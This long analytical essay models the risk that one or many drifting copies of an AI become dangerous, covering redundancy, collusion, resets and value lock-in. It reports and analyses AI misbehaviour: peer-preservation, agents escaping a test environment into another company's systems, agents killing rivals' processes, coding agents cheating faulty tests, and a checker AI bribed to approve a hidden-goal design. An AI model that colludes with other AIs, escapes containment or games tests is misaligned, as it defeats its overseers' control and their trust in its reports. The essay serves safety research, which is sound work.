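The newest of these studies asks whether mixing models from different families is worth the trouble. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

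false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate of false agreement for independent models, and the second is the increase from correlated errors. In the experiment, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula gives a drop in false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25%, false agreement is 9.5%. Halving both models' error rates to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower false agreement to 4.2%.

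The measured results were similarly modest. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity in two ways and found that mixing families made no consistent difference. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with one method, and 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them with the other. They also cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the standard formula for averaging correlated votes, this implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which even 1,000 judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

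They also looked for a way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, they don't contradict themselves, and the method misses the error. A bad value that many copies held consistently would be equally hard to detect this way.

Multiple-choice questions and factual claims are an imperfect guide to values. Two models with very different constitutions might miss the same chemistry question and still disagree about whether to help someone build a weapon. The models in these studies also didn't keep learning on the job, so their shared errors don't show how quickly copies would lose the flaws they started with. But these models shared many mistakes even though they had separate makers. Copies of one snapshot would start with all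 the same flaws. The third premise holds only if their different jobs remove those flaws from some copies without giving most copies the same new ones.

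## Whether one dangerous copy is enough

Whether one dangerous copy would be enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what it could do before it met resistance and on whether the other 999 copies would fight it, stand aside or join in.

Whether one dangerous copy is enough also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Taking control of the world would be very hard for one AI among many. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay that argues against AI doom, thinks a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of other human and artificial agents, and that the gains from specialisation make this extremely unlikely. Even *AI could defeat all of us combined*, which takes the danger seriously, describes AIs of roughly human ability that could win by outnumbering people and working together. But starting a war or a pandemic might be far easier than taking control of the world, and a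 copy that wanted only to destroy would not have to keep power afterwards.

### Guards who might be traitors

Nuclear sites face a similar problem with human guards. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make a site less secure for three reasons. Each new guard might be working with the terrorists, guards may slack off when they expect their colleagues to cope, and an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of the three hypotheses.

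Sagan illustrated the slacking with an invented rule. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough to stop an attack, and the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56% and six stop none.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how each guard's effectiveness changes as more are added, which nobody knew. If each extra guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, protection peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well past 15 guards. Each guard's effectiveness might even rise at first as more are added, since guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from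 an attack because they expected to be outgunned. Bunn thought mock attacks could supply some of the missing data.

He also gave two answers to the worry about traitors. A larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone where one insider could cause a catastrophe. (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.) A larger force can also outfight a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With 20 guards, it becomes 19 against four.

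Bunn assumes one traitor in each force, although the larger force is more likely to have one. Suppose each guard has an independent 5% chance of being a traitor. A force of five then has a 23% chance of containing at least one traitor, and a force of 20 has a 64% chance. But the chance that the traitors and the three attackers together would match or outnumber the loyal guards is 23% in the small force and about two in 10 million in the large one. If the 5% were instead the chance of a recruiting failure that made every guard a traitor, the 15 extra guards would not help.

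The same arithmetic applies to copies of an AI. Suppose the company with 1,000 copies puts them in pairs, and no copy can do anything drastic unless its partner agrees. If the copies are independent and each has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 63%, but the chance that both copies in any pair are dangerous is 0.05%. With the mild flaw in the snapshot from the earlier example, pairing lowers the risk from 10% to about 0.5%. If the copies are either all dangerous or all safe, the risk is 0.1% with or without pairs.

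In other ways, though, the comparison with guards makes the copies look safer than they are. A two-person rule works at a weapons store because the weapon is behind a locked door that one person can't open alone. The copy at the freight broker may have an internet connection and a budget, and may work without a partner. Guards are also on site to fight intruders, whereas the other 999 copies have jobs in haulage and hospital supplies, and may not know that anything is wrong even if their values are good.

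### One AI against the rest

The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* models the question mathematically. It assumes that someone has found a way to make an AI serve any given person and runs many instances for different people, in the hope that if one gets out of control, the others will shut it down.

In one model, each of n AIs has a capability, X, drawn at random from the same distribution, and a chance p of going out of control. If one does, the others try to shut it down, and they succeed if their combined strength is greater than its capability. In the simplest version they can't cooperate, so their combined strength is just that of the most capable one among them. The outcome then depends entirely on whether the most capable AI goes out of control. If it does, the others can't stop it, and if it doesn't, it can stop any of them. Adding more AIs therefore doesn't reduce the risk, and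 it raises the risk if more capable AIs are harder to align.

At the other extreme, the AIs cooperate perfectly and their capabilities add up. For example, if capabilities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance of catastrophe soon becomes tiny as n grows. The full version of the model lies between these extremes:

strength of the others = a × (total capability of the M that take part) ÷ M^c

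The AIs choose the M that makes them strongest. The number c measures how difficult it is for them to cooperate. At c = 0 they cooperate perfectly, and at c = 1 or more they gain nothing from working together. At c = 0.5, nine equal AIs together are three times as strong as one, and a hundred are ten times as strong. The number a describes whether it is easier to escape or to capture. When a is below 1, the errant AI has the advantage, perhaps because it can hide its intentions until the best moment.

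Nobody knows these numbers, so the post draws them at random from ranges its author finds plausible. The chance of going out of control averages 5%, c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and a is usually below 1, with a median of about 0.37. Each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, so a few AIs end up far ahead of the rest, and the gap widens with time. An AI one standard deviation above the median is about 2.7 times as capable as the median AI early on, and about 24 times as capable in the later scenario.

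In the early simulations, the chance of catastrophe in 95% of the draws was 15% or less with 10 AIs and 1% or less with 200. In the later scenario, the chance was still quite likely to exceed 10% even with 200 AIs. According to the post, redundancy is therefore advisable while superhuman AI is new, but its value will probably fall, perhaps quickly.

The early figures look too optimistic for the assumptions behind them. At the middle value of each assumption, the strongest of 200 AIs is typically about 15 times as capable as the middle-ranked one. With a cooperation cost of 0.5, the other 199 together are as strong as about 27 middle-ranked AIs, and the errant AI's advantage reduces that to about 10. The strongest AI would therefore usually escape if it went out of control, and the second strongest often would too. That implies roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe, while the post gives 1% or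 less. The published figures would fit better if the defenders had the advantage. The decline over time doesn't depend on this, because it comes from the widening gap between the strongest AI and the rest.

Copies of one snapshot start from a more favourable position than either scenario, because at first they are all equally capable. The post leaves out alliances among errant AIs, but these are easy to add when the copies are equal. If the dangerous copies can work together as easily as the safe ones, the question is how many of the 1,000 would have to be dangerous for them to avoid capture.

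| Dangerous copies' advantage | Number needed if c = 0.5 | Number needed if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 |
| 3 times | 100 | 250 |
| 10 times | 10 | 91 |
| 32 times | 1 | 31 |

A 3-times advantage means that a is one third, and so on. If cooperation uses up resources, that favours the dangerous copies, because their small group loses less to it than the large group of safe copies does. If half of the safe copies did nothing to stop the dangerous ones, most of the numbers in the table would fall by about half.

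The harm curve is therefore roughly low until the dangerous copies can hold off the rest, then very high. One copy is enough only in the bottom row. In the row above, where it takes ten, independent copies would cause a catastrophe about once in 10 million times, but the mild flaw would cause one about 5% of the time. The post assumes that the AIs' capabilities are independent and mentions correlation between them as a complication. That correlation would matter less here than correlation between the AIs' values.

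The model also leaves out time. It compares the strength of the two sides as if both were ready to fight, but a copy might do its damage before any other copy noticed. Copies that start out equal may not stay equal either. One that spends three years in a research laboratory with plenty of computing power might learn to do things that 999 copies that became experts in freight and video games could not match.

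### Why good AIs might still lose

Some people think the real imbalance could be as bad as the 32-fold advantage in the bottom row. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that powerful, good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and they may lack resources.

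A simple calculation shows how the first of these could work. Suppose there are 20 ways to cause a catastrophe, and the defenders have a 95% chance of blocking each one. If an attacker can try all 20, the chance that every defence holds is only 36%. This is the weakest-link formula again, with defences in place of copies. Stacking several imperfect defences helps only if they all guard against the same attack; a second filter against pathogens, for example, does not protect the power grid.

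A dangerous copy would also have more options. According to a passage on brain-like AGI that Max Ra quotes in a forum comment, an out-of-control AGI can steal resources, manipulate people with lies, and start wars or pandemics, and it doesn't have to keep a group of human partners in agreement. A good AGI has fewer options because it refuses to do such things.

The law would restrict the good AGI further. If it belongs to a company, the company is responsible for what it does. It can't break into another firm's computers because it suspects the AI running there is dangerous, and it may have to persuade the owner, the police, or a foreign government to act. If the suspect AI has done nothing illegal, there may be no lawful way to stop it. But a lawful defender can openly hire people, borrow money, and call the authorities and expect them to believe it, while a copy in hiding has to do without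 most of that.

The problem of trust would be especially bad for copies of one AI. Suppose the company discovers that the copy at a logistics firm has been preparing an attack. The other copies may share its flaw, so the company would be reckless to give them emergency powers, and might sensibly switch off every copy. That would be good if it ended the attack, but if the dangerous copy had already moved to computers the company didn't control, switching off the other 999 would remove the defenders and leave the attacker running.

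Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve all this. The remaining options are drastic, and he thinks none of them is likely to happen: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, letting friendly AGIs defend the world without human permission, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. His argument covers AGIs built anywhere in the world, including by careless or hostile people, so it is broader than the case of one company's copies. But if it is right, the harm curve is already high at one dangerous copy.

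### If the defenders have the same technology

The most detailed reply comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes a well-known scenario in which a superintelligent AI uses a dozen biological weapons to kill nearly everybody in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI in this story becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

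Buterin estimates what defenders could do with comparable technology. Better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected by another factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a further factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce spread 18-fold. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles. But one measles case infects roughly 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so stopping it would take a reduction at the upper end of his range. After a tenfold reduction, it would still spread slowly.

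Buterin expects defenders to win in computer security in the long run. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many holes, but if everyone has one, software companies will run it before they release their programs. He acknowledges that this is more optimistic than the usual expert view. He suggests protecting people against a superhumanly persuasive AI by giving them their own AI, slightly weaker but on their side, to analyse what they hear.

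Buterin doesn't expect people to win cleanly, but he argues that defences would deter an AI from attacking if they made the attack likely to fail at least partly. He would rather make targets harder to hurt than build systems that hunt for attackers, because a powerful AI could take over those systems.

The disagreement with Byrnes seems to be about how much time there is to install defences and how far ahead the attacker is. Filters, sensors and verified software protect people only once somebody has installed them, and most would not yet be in place if an attack came in the first months of AGI. Buterin concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline, and says his arguments grow stronger the longer the timeline is. He also thinks defence becomes hopeless when one actor is far ahead of everybody else, and Byrnes would presumably agree.

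Copies of a snapshot satisfy Buterin's main condition at first, since none is ahead of the rest. But they may fail his other condition, that the attacker doesn't control all the people or AIs in charge of local security. If 1,000 towns entrusted their security to 1,000 copies of the same AI, a flaw in the snapshot could break that condition in every town at once. Deterrence is also less reliable against many drifting copies than against one calculating superintelligence. A copy whose judgement has drifted along with its values might attack even when it is very likely to lose, and deterrence has to work on even the least sensible of thousands of copies.

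One dangerous copy among many equals would probably fail to take over the world, because it would have to win against everyone for a long time. It is less certain that it would fail to do irreversible damage, since one success with one weapon might be enough. Better defences would mean that a catastrophe took more dangerous copies, but most of those defences don't exist yet.

### Whether the other copies would resist or join

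The argument so far assumes that the copies that aren't attacking would side with humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks superintelligent AIs wouldn't. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals living alongside humanity, and argues that they would naturally “cooperate with each other but not with humanity”. He thinks they could make binding agreements by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do.

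He gives the example of an AI that designs a machine, with the secret goal of making as many staples as possible, and another that checks the design, with the secret goal of making paperclips. The human supervisors hope that the checker will report anything suspicious, since it gains nothing from staples. But the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. Half a universe of paperclips is far more than the humans would allow, so the checker accepts, and the difference between the two AIs' goals does not protect the humans.

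*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* reaches the same conclusion without any exotic reasoning about code. Colonial powers that hated one another still divided up other people's land. In the post's example, a member of a tribe tries to play two such powers off against each other by offering one of them help with a trap. The offer is good, but the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, they understand each other's hints, and each can use news of the offer as a bargaining chip. Before the tribe's next meeting, the rival power has made a better offer. The weaker party loses because it seldom takes part in the negotiations, even though nobody set out to exclude it.

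Bargains like these could also look legitimate. The blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to the hope, in the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, that a variety of AIs will restrain one another as the branches of the American government do. The post raises the possibility that the AIs would deal with one another by voluntary agreement, with proper checks among themselves, and still form an unchecked government over people.

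Eric Drexler rejects the idea that advanced AIs will inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists the conditions that make a conspiracy fragile: many participants, a plot that fails if even one defects, different histories and opposing goals, little communication, one-time decisions, and little shared knowledge of the situation. He thinks developers can arrange all of these, and that doing so would often be good engineering anyway.

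The 1,000 copies meet only some of these conditions. There are many of them, and drift gives them different histories. But they all began as the same AI, work for years instead of answering one question, and know a good deal about their shared situation. Drexler's proposal relies on specialised systems that don't change as they work, and he would rather nobody built anything like a brain-like AGI. He argues that designers can prevent collusion if they set out to, not that any large group of AIs will prevent it without such design.

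The chance that a defector exposes a plot depends partly on how many copies the plot needs. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. By the weakest-link formula, a plot among 10 copies stays secret 90% of the time, one among 100 copies 37% of the time, and one among 500 less than 1% of the time. Each plotter's expected gain also shrinks as the group grows. If the plot has an even chance of success and the plotters share the gains equally, each can expect 5% of the total in a group of 10, but only 0.1% in a group of 500. An AI that already gains more than that by serving people has no reason to join.

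Both calculations depend on assumptions that Yudkowsky would reject. AIs that can verify each other's commitments don't have to worry that one of them will inform on the rest. Plotters also don't have to split everything, since one that cares only about distant galaxies and one that wants the Earth could each get nearly all they want. But a brain-like AGI might not be able to prove its commitments. Its values are in billions of learned weights that nobody currently knows how to read, and it would have to learn to read them before it could prove anything about its values to another AI.

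Drift probably makes it harder for the copies to plot together, more because they can no longer predict one another than because their values conflict. When first deployed, each copy can predict the others perfectly by asking what it would do itself. After three years at a hospital supplier, a copy can't be sure how the copy at the freight broker would respond to a proposal, and asking may be risky.

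One reply to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* points out a weakness in applying the colonial story to a mixed population. AIs that partly share human values could form a natural coalition around those values, unlike AIs that want power for unrelated ends. A coalition seems the better description if the snapshot was good and only a few copies have drifted past the danger line, because most copies would still care about people and wouldn't want to divide up the world. If a flaw has pulled the average below the line, there may be no such coalition, and the colonial story fits better.

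Whether one dangerous copy is enough may depend on the copies with middling scores. A copy at 55 on the 0-to-100 score is just above the danger line, but it might still ignore a dangerous copy in return for something it wanted, or because it decided that other firms' AIs were not its concern. The diversity argument depends on copies that will act against a dangerous one even when they lose something by it, which is a stricter requirement than being safe.

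### How groups of today's AI agents behave

Current language models show some signs of solidarity. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models tested, from several companies, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, although nobody had given them that goal. The researchers suggested that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or “something resembling AI solidarity” (Fortune, 2026). The models may also be copying the loyalty that people show in the text they learned from. The research organisation METR has documented cases of agents giving up their own chance of completing a task for the benefit of the group (i24NEWS, *AI agents are learning to work together*, 2026). In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Laurmaa,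 *Peer pressure works on AI agents*, 2026).

Other agents have fought. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several agents to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without telling them about one another. Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that rivals were sabotaging them and had begun to fight back, even killing each other's processes. This is evidence that AIs with incompatible goals don't automatically make a deal, but it gives little reason to think their rivalry would protect anyone, since the fight didn't help the people who wanted a working program.

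A classical result in computer science, on what are called Byzantine faults, is that a group whose members must agree on something can tolerate traitors only if they make up less than a third of it, or at most two in a group of seven. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven language-model agents kept working on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members. An honest agent can check a sum for itself and ignore the other agents, but it can't stop a pandemic just by knowing the right answer. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups withstand random failures better as they gain members and connections, but deliberate failures are much harder to withstand.

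*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) cites work in which a single deceptive agent wiped out everything a group had gained by cooperating, and other work in which coordination got worse as groups grew. Many of the failures in its own tests came from groups that never reached a decision. A thousand safe copies that could not agree on a response would do little to stop a dangerous one. A large conspiracy would have the same difficulty, but in the model above it hurts the larger side more.

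A study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, summarised in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026), comes closest to testing whether bad conduct spreads or meets resistance. Vaid gave AI coding agents exercises with a faulty automated test and told them not to cheat it, though they could report the fault. In one experiment, 94% of agents that had seen a colleague take a shortcut without consequences cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In another, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated.

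In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after a single planted violation. Warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. This roughly fits the diversity argument, in which sound members contain the damage but don't prevent it. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 spotted the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut, while others were much easier to lead astray. If a thousand copies all came from a model that resists, there would probably be little to contain, but if the model gives in, there might be no copies left to post warnings. The honest agents also had several rounds to object, and the worst that could happen in the meantime was a badly written program.

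## Design choices that change how far copies drift

The company in our example ran 1,000 copies, started them all from one snapshot and let them learn for years without a break. It could have made each of these choices differently, so it has partial control over how many copies there are, how far they drift and how much they vary. Each of these affects the chance that at least one copy becomes dangerous, the chance that most do, or both.

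### Replacing old copies with fresh ones

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how replacing copies could limit drift among emulations, software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. An employer could save the state of one emulation and test copies of it exhaustively, using staged situations and direct inspection of the software, until their loyalties were clear. It could then run as many copies as it liked. Each copy would consent to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state, to keep experience from changing the copies' values.

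If copies drift by a random walk, resetting them regularly greatly reduces the risk. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies have a 0.06% chance of producing a dangerous one in their first year. If the company replaces every copy once a year, it faces that 0.06% risk four times in four years, or about 0.2% in total. Without resets, the four-year risk is over 99.99%. The interval matters because most of the danger comes from copies that have had time to drift far. Resets every two years would leave the four-year risk at 56%.

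Resets do less against sudden changes. Suppose each copy instead has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an experience that immediately makes it dangerous, much as a single refund abruptly changed the customer-service agent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 copies becomes dangerous within four years is then 33%, with or without resets. A yearly reset would still remove such a copy after six months on average, but by then it might have done its damage or moved itself elsewhere.

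Drift that all the copies share is easier to contain. If ordinary work lowered every score by 5 points a year on top of the random steps, about 27% of the copies would cross the danger line within four years. With yearly resets, the average score would never fall below 75, and the chance that any of the 1,000 copies would cross the line within four years is about 10%.

But resetting copies doesn't fix a flaw in the saved snapshot. Every fresh copy starts with the same flaw, and the reset erases any experience that might have corrected it.

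### What a reset throws away

A reset copy at the freight broker would have to relearn the customs codes and the customers. It might also be out of date in ways that matter for safety. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI that learns from reward, argues that a fixed system isn't automatically safer, because the world keeps changing after testing.

Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot once an emulation has learned what a job requires, then using short-lived copies of it. The company could train one copy until it is competent in freight, then reset all its freight copies to that state. But the new snapshot would already contain a year or so of drift, so the company would have to test it as thoroughly as the original.

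The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, thinks that relying on short-lived copies of a single mind could greatly reduce innovation. The mind that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

In some fields, resetting copies may lose less. *ContinualDrive* (2026) describes tests of software that plans a self-driving car's movements. The researchers updated it after deployment with records of real driving, one type of situation at a time. In simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next, no update method measurably improved on the original, and in a much larger set of tests every final version they checked did worse. But brain-like AGI is supposed to learn far better than this, and the better it learns, the more it loses in a reset.

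The company might try to save the knowledge by giving each fresh copy its predecessor's notes, but the notes can also pass on the drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The models were instructed to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed them to favour the environment instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal over 30 rounds. The newer models hardly drifted when they started afresh. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini and could see its record, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently went back to the original goal.

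Another of their experiments more closely resembles a copy reading its predecessor's files. A model pursued profit for 15 rounds, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers did much better, so reasoning may help a model resist its predecessor's habits.

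Screening the notes might not be enough. Zhao and colleagues found that adding memories made agents less safe even when each memory was harmless, so a reviewer who read the notes one at a time could miss the problem.

A company could also leave a copy alone until a test raises concern. *SafeAnchor* (2026) describes a method in which developers check how many of 200 harmful requests a language model refuses each time it has learned a new subject. If the refusal rate has fallen too far below its starting level, they briefly retrain the model on both safety examples and the new material, so that it keeps most of what it learned. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose limiting how much experience a system may accumulate, based on how far ahead anyone can predict its behaviour. They also propose circuit breakers that pause or undo learning.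 They warn that prediction may be hard, because tiny differences in experience could grow into large differences in behaviour, as small disturbances do in weather.

These methods keep more of what a copy has learned, but a copy with hidden aims could pass the tests. A scheduled reset also removes dangerous copies that nobody has noticed, if they became dangerous after the snapshot.

### Pooling what the copies learn

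Once a year, the company could combine what the copies have learned into one shared update, rather than discard it, and restart all 1,000 copies from the result. The simplest method is to average their weights. If values averaged in the same way, independent drifts would nearly cancel. If the copies' scores spread by 6 points over the year, their average would typically be within about 0.2 points of the snapshot. The chance of at least one dangerous copy would be about as low as with yearly resets, and the firms might keep the skills their copies had learned.

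Pooling would not cancel a shift that all the copies share. If work lowered every copy's score by 5 points a year, each shared update would start from a lower average than the last. After six years the average would reach the danger line, and all the copies would be near it because pooling had kept them alike.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged pairs of language models by combining the small add-ons that training had produced in each. When one model had become broadly misaligned from training on bad medical advice and the other from training on risky financial advice, an equal mixture kept 92% to 95% of the misalignment. When a misaligned model's add-on was combined with one from harmless training, at most 1% remained.

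The merged models could still be harmful in narrower ways. When 40% of one mixture came from harmless training, the model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its general misalignment. A company that tested only for general misalignment might approve such an update and send it to every hospital supplier.

Averaging can also lose skills. Zhou and Rodolà studied models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A model trained on two such tasks together found a secret word about 24% of the time, but merging two models that had each trained on one task never achieved more than 13%. *M-Loss* (2026) notes that simple averaging works poorly when the models' training has diverged, and *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) finds that merging fails when the models' changes conflict. Hanson expects the same trouble with emulations that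 have adapted to different tasks. Averaging a copy that spent three years in freight with one that spent three years in video games may not produce anything useful.

Training one model on all 1,000 firms' records could work better. In the driving tests, this recovered much of what the step-by-step updates had lost, though the result didn't beat the original. But the company would need every firm to hand over its records, and many would refuse.

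Another method is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's output. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models (the teachers) a preference for a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained other models (the students) on the numbers. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, in 97% of runs the student became more likely to name the animal than any comparison model did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. So a company could remove every questionable sentence from the pooled data and still spread one copy's values to the others, especially if they all came from one snapshot.

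Copies might also share written skills or memories. *FederatedSkill* (2026) describes a system in which agents at different organisations exchange skill improvements without sharing private data. It recommends screening these improvements, since criminals could use a similar system to develop better hacking agents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that one corrupted agent could spread harmful knowledge or habits through a shared memory. A single bad copy contributes only a thousandth of the result when the company averages weights, but a shared memory can pass that copy's advice undiluted to all the others.

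### Fewer copies or more snapshots

Running fewer copies lowers the chance of at least one dangerous copy, but that chance is still 71% if 100 copies drift for four years without resets. It also leaves 900 firms without a copy. If the 100 copies took on everyone's work, and drift depended on experience rather than elapsed time, each would gain 40 years' worth of experience in four years, and about 43 would cross the danger line. Running fewer copies also doesn't fix a flaw in the snapshot.

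The company could make it less likely that most copies are dangerous by raising five AIs separately, testing each one, and running 200 copies from a snapshot of each. This is a form of designed diversity if the developers deliberately vary the AIs' drives or upbringing. The company could also reset each copy to its original snapshot every year.

The table compares the plans over four years. It assumes that each snapshot has a 5% chance of a flaw that makes all its copies dangerous, and that copies of a snapshot without the flaw follow the random walk, with no shared drift. The pooling row also assumes that averaging the copies' weights averages their values.

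| Plan | At least one dangerous copy | More than half dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot, no resets | over 99.99% | 5% |
| One snapshot, no resets, only 100 copies | 73% | 5% |
| One snapshot, yearly pooling | 5.2% | 5% |
| One snapshot, yearly resets | 5.2% | 5% |
| Five snapshots, no resets | over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| Five snapshots, yearly resets | 23% | 0.1% |
| Five snapshots, yearly resets, half of the flaw risk shared | 15% | 2.5% |

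Using five snapshots with yearly resets lowers both risks compared with letting copies of one snapshot drift. The resets limit drift, and the separate snapshots make it unlikely that one flaw reaches most of the copies.

Five snapshots compare less favourably with a single snapshot and yearly resets. They raise the chance of at least one dangerous copy from about 5% to 23%, because there are five chances of a flaw instead of one. A flawed snapshot would also produce 200 dangerous copies at once. In the earlier model of AIs trying to capture one another, 100 AIs could hold off the rest if they had a threefold advantage and cooperation was fairly burdensome. If that is realistic, the company might do better to put all its effort into one snapshot.

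Several snapshots could, however, make flaws easier to find. The company could give all five the same dilemma and investigate any that gave an unusual answer. If this caught four out of five flaws before release, each snapshot's risk would fall from 5% to 1%. The chance of at least one dangerous copy would then be about 5%, the same as with a single snapshot, and a majority of copies would almost never be dangerous at once. But a comparison can't expose a flaw that all five snapshots share, or one that a snapshot deliberately hides. If the company had to divide a fixed testing budget among the five, the risk for each might rise.

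Shulman describes how two states that distrust each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, copied from emulations on both sides. Each inspector could independently alert the outside world, and the states would regularly return the whole team to saved states. The company could also mix lineages by extending the earlier pairing rule, so that one copy from each snapshot must approve any drastic action. The chance that all five snapshots are flawed is about 3 in 10 million if flaws are independent, but 2.5% if half the flaw risk is shared.

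The snapshots' independence therefore matters more to this plan than their number. Separately built language models share many mistakes, so the last row of the table is probably a better guide than the one above it. To make the snapshots' flaws less alike, the company would have to vary whatever causes them, perhaps with different reward functions and teams. It would also have to pay for five training runs instead of one.

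### Preserving values for a very long time

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) concludes that an institution run by AGIs could feasibly keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years. The institution can easily preserve a record of its goals by storing the same data in many places. If damage strikes each place independently, the chance that it corrupts most of them falls exponentially as their number grows. To protect calculations, the institution can run each step several times and use the most common result. The number of repetitions needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

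These methods guarantee that a computer runs its program correctly, but a correctly running AI may still learn something that changes its values. Forethought proposes giving less power to copies that have learned a lot than to copies that have changed little. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and have them discuss what to do. Copies that keep learning would do work that needs long experience, such as research, and less experienced copies would supervise them.

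Byrnes doubts that a fresh copy could judge the decisions of a copy that has spent months on a problem. Forethought accepts that a fresh copy acting as supervisor might misjudge many individual actions, but thinks it could still prevent catastrophic ones. That seems plausible for obviously drastic actions, but less so for harmless-looking steps in a long plan.

Forethought also proposes majority votes to remove random drift. After four years of the random walk, each copy has a 1.2% chance of having crossed the danger line. If the copies drift independently, the chance that three or more out of five have crossed it is about one in 50,000.

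These measures would preserve bad values as reliably as good ones. Shulman notes that a government could fill its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one saved state, with perhaps one copy for every resident, and replace them all before their views could change. It might use them to uphold a democratic constitution, or to create “an appalling and permanent totalitarianism”. Human dictators have to worry that their soldiers will change sides. If the soldiers were copies, drift might be the citizens' best hope of this happening, and resets would prevent that drift.

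Milder uses of these methods have drawbacks too. An institution that feared drift enough might stop its AIs from considering any argument that tended to change their minds, which Forethought notes could end progress in philosophy. Forethought also says that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AIs might matter morally as well.

### The case for accepting some drift

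Hanson thinks people are too eager to control the values of digital minds. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that human cultures now change quickly but face little of the competition that used to eliminate harmful changes, and he suggests that falling birth rates are one result. Digital minds would probably face much stronger competition, which might keep their cultures workable. But if people effectively enslaved them to prevent misalignment, they couldn't develop their own cultures. Hanson fears that civilisation would then keep drifting until the digital minds revolted, which could be bad for humans.

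He would therefore let AIs' values change about as much as human values would have changed without AIs, even if the changes came faster. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he worries that people might prevent this by hating AIs too much, or by loving them so much that they protect them from competition.

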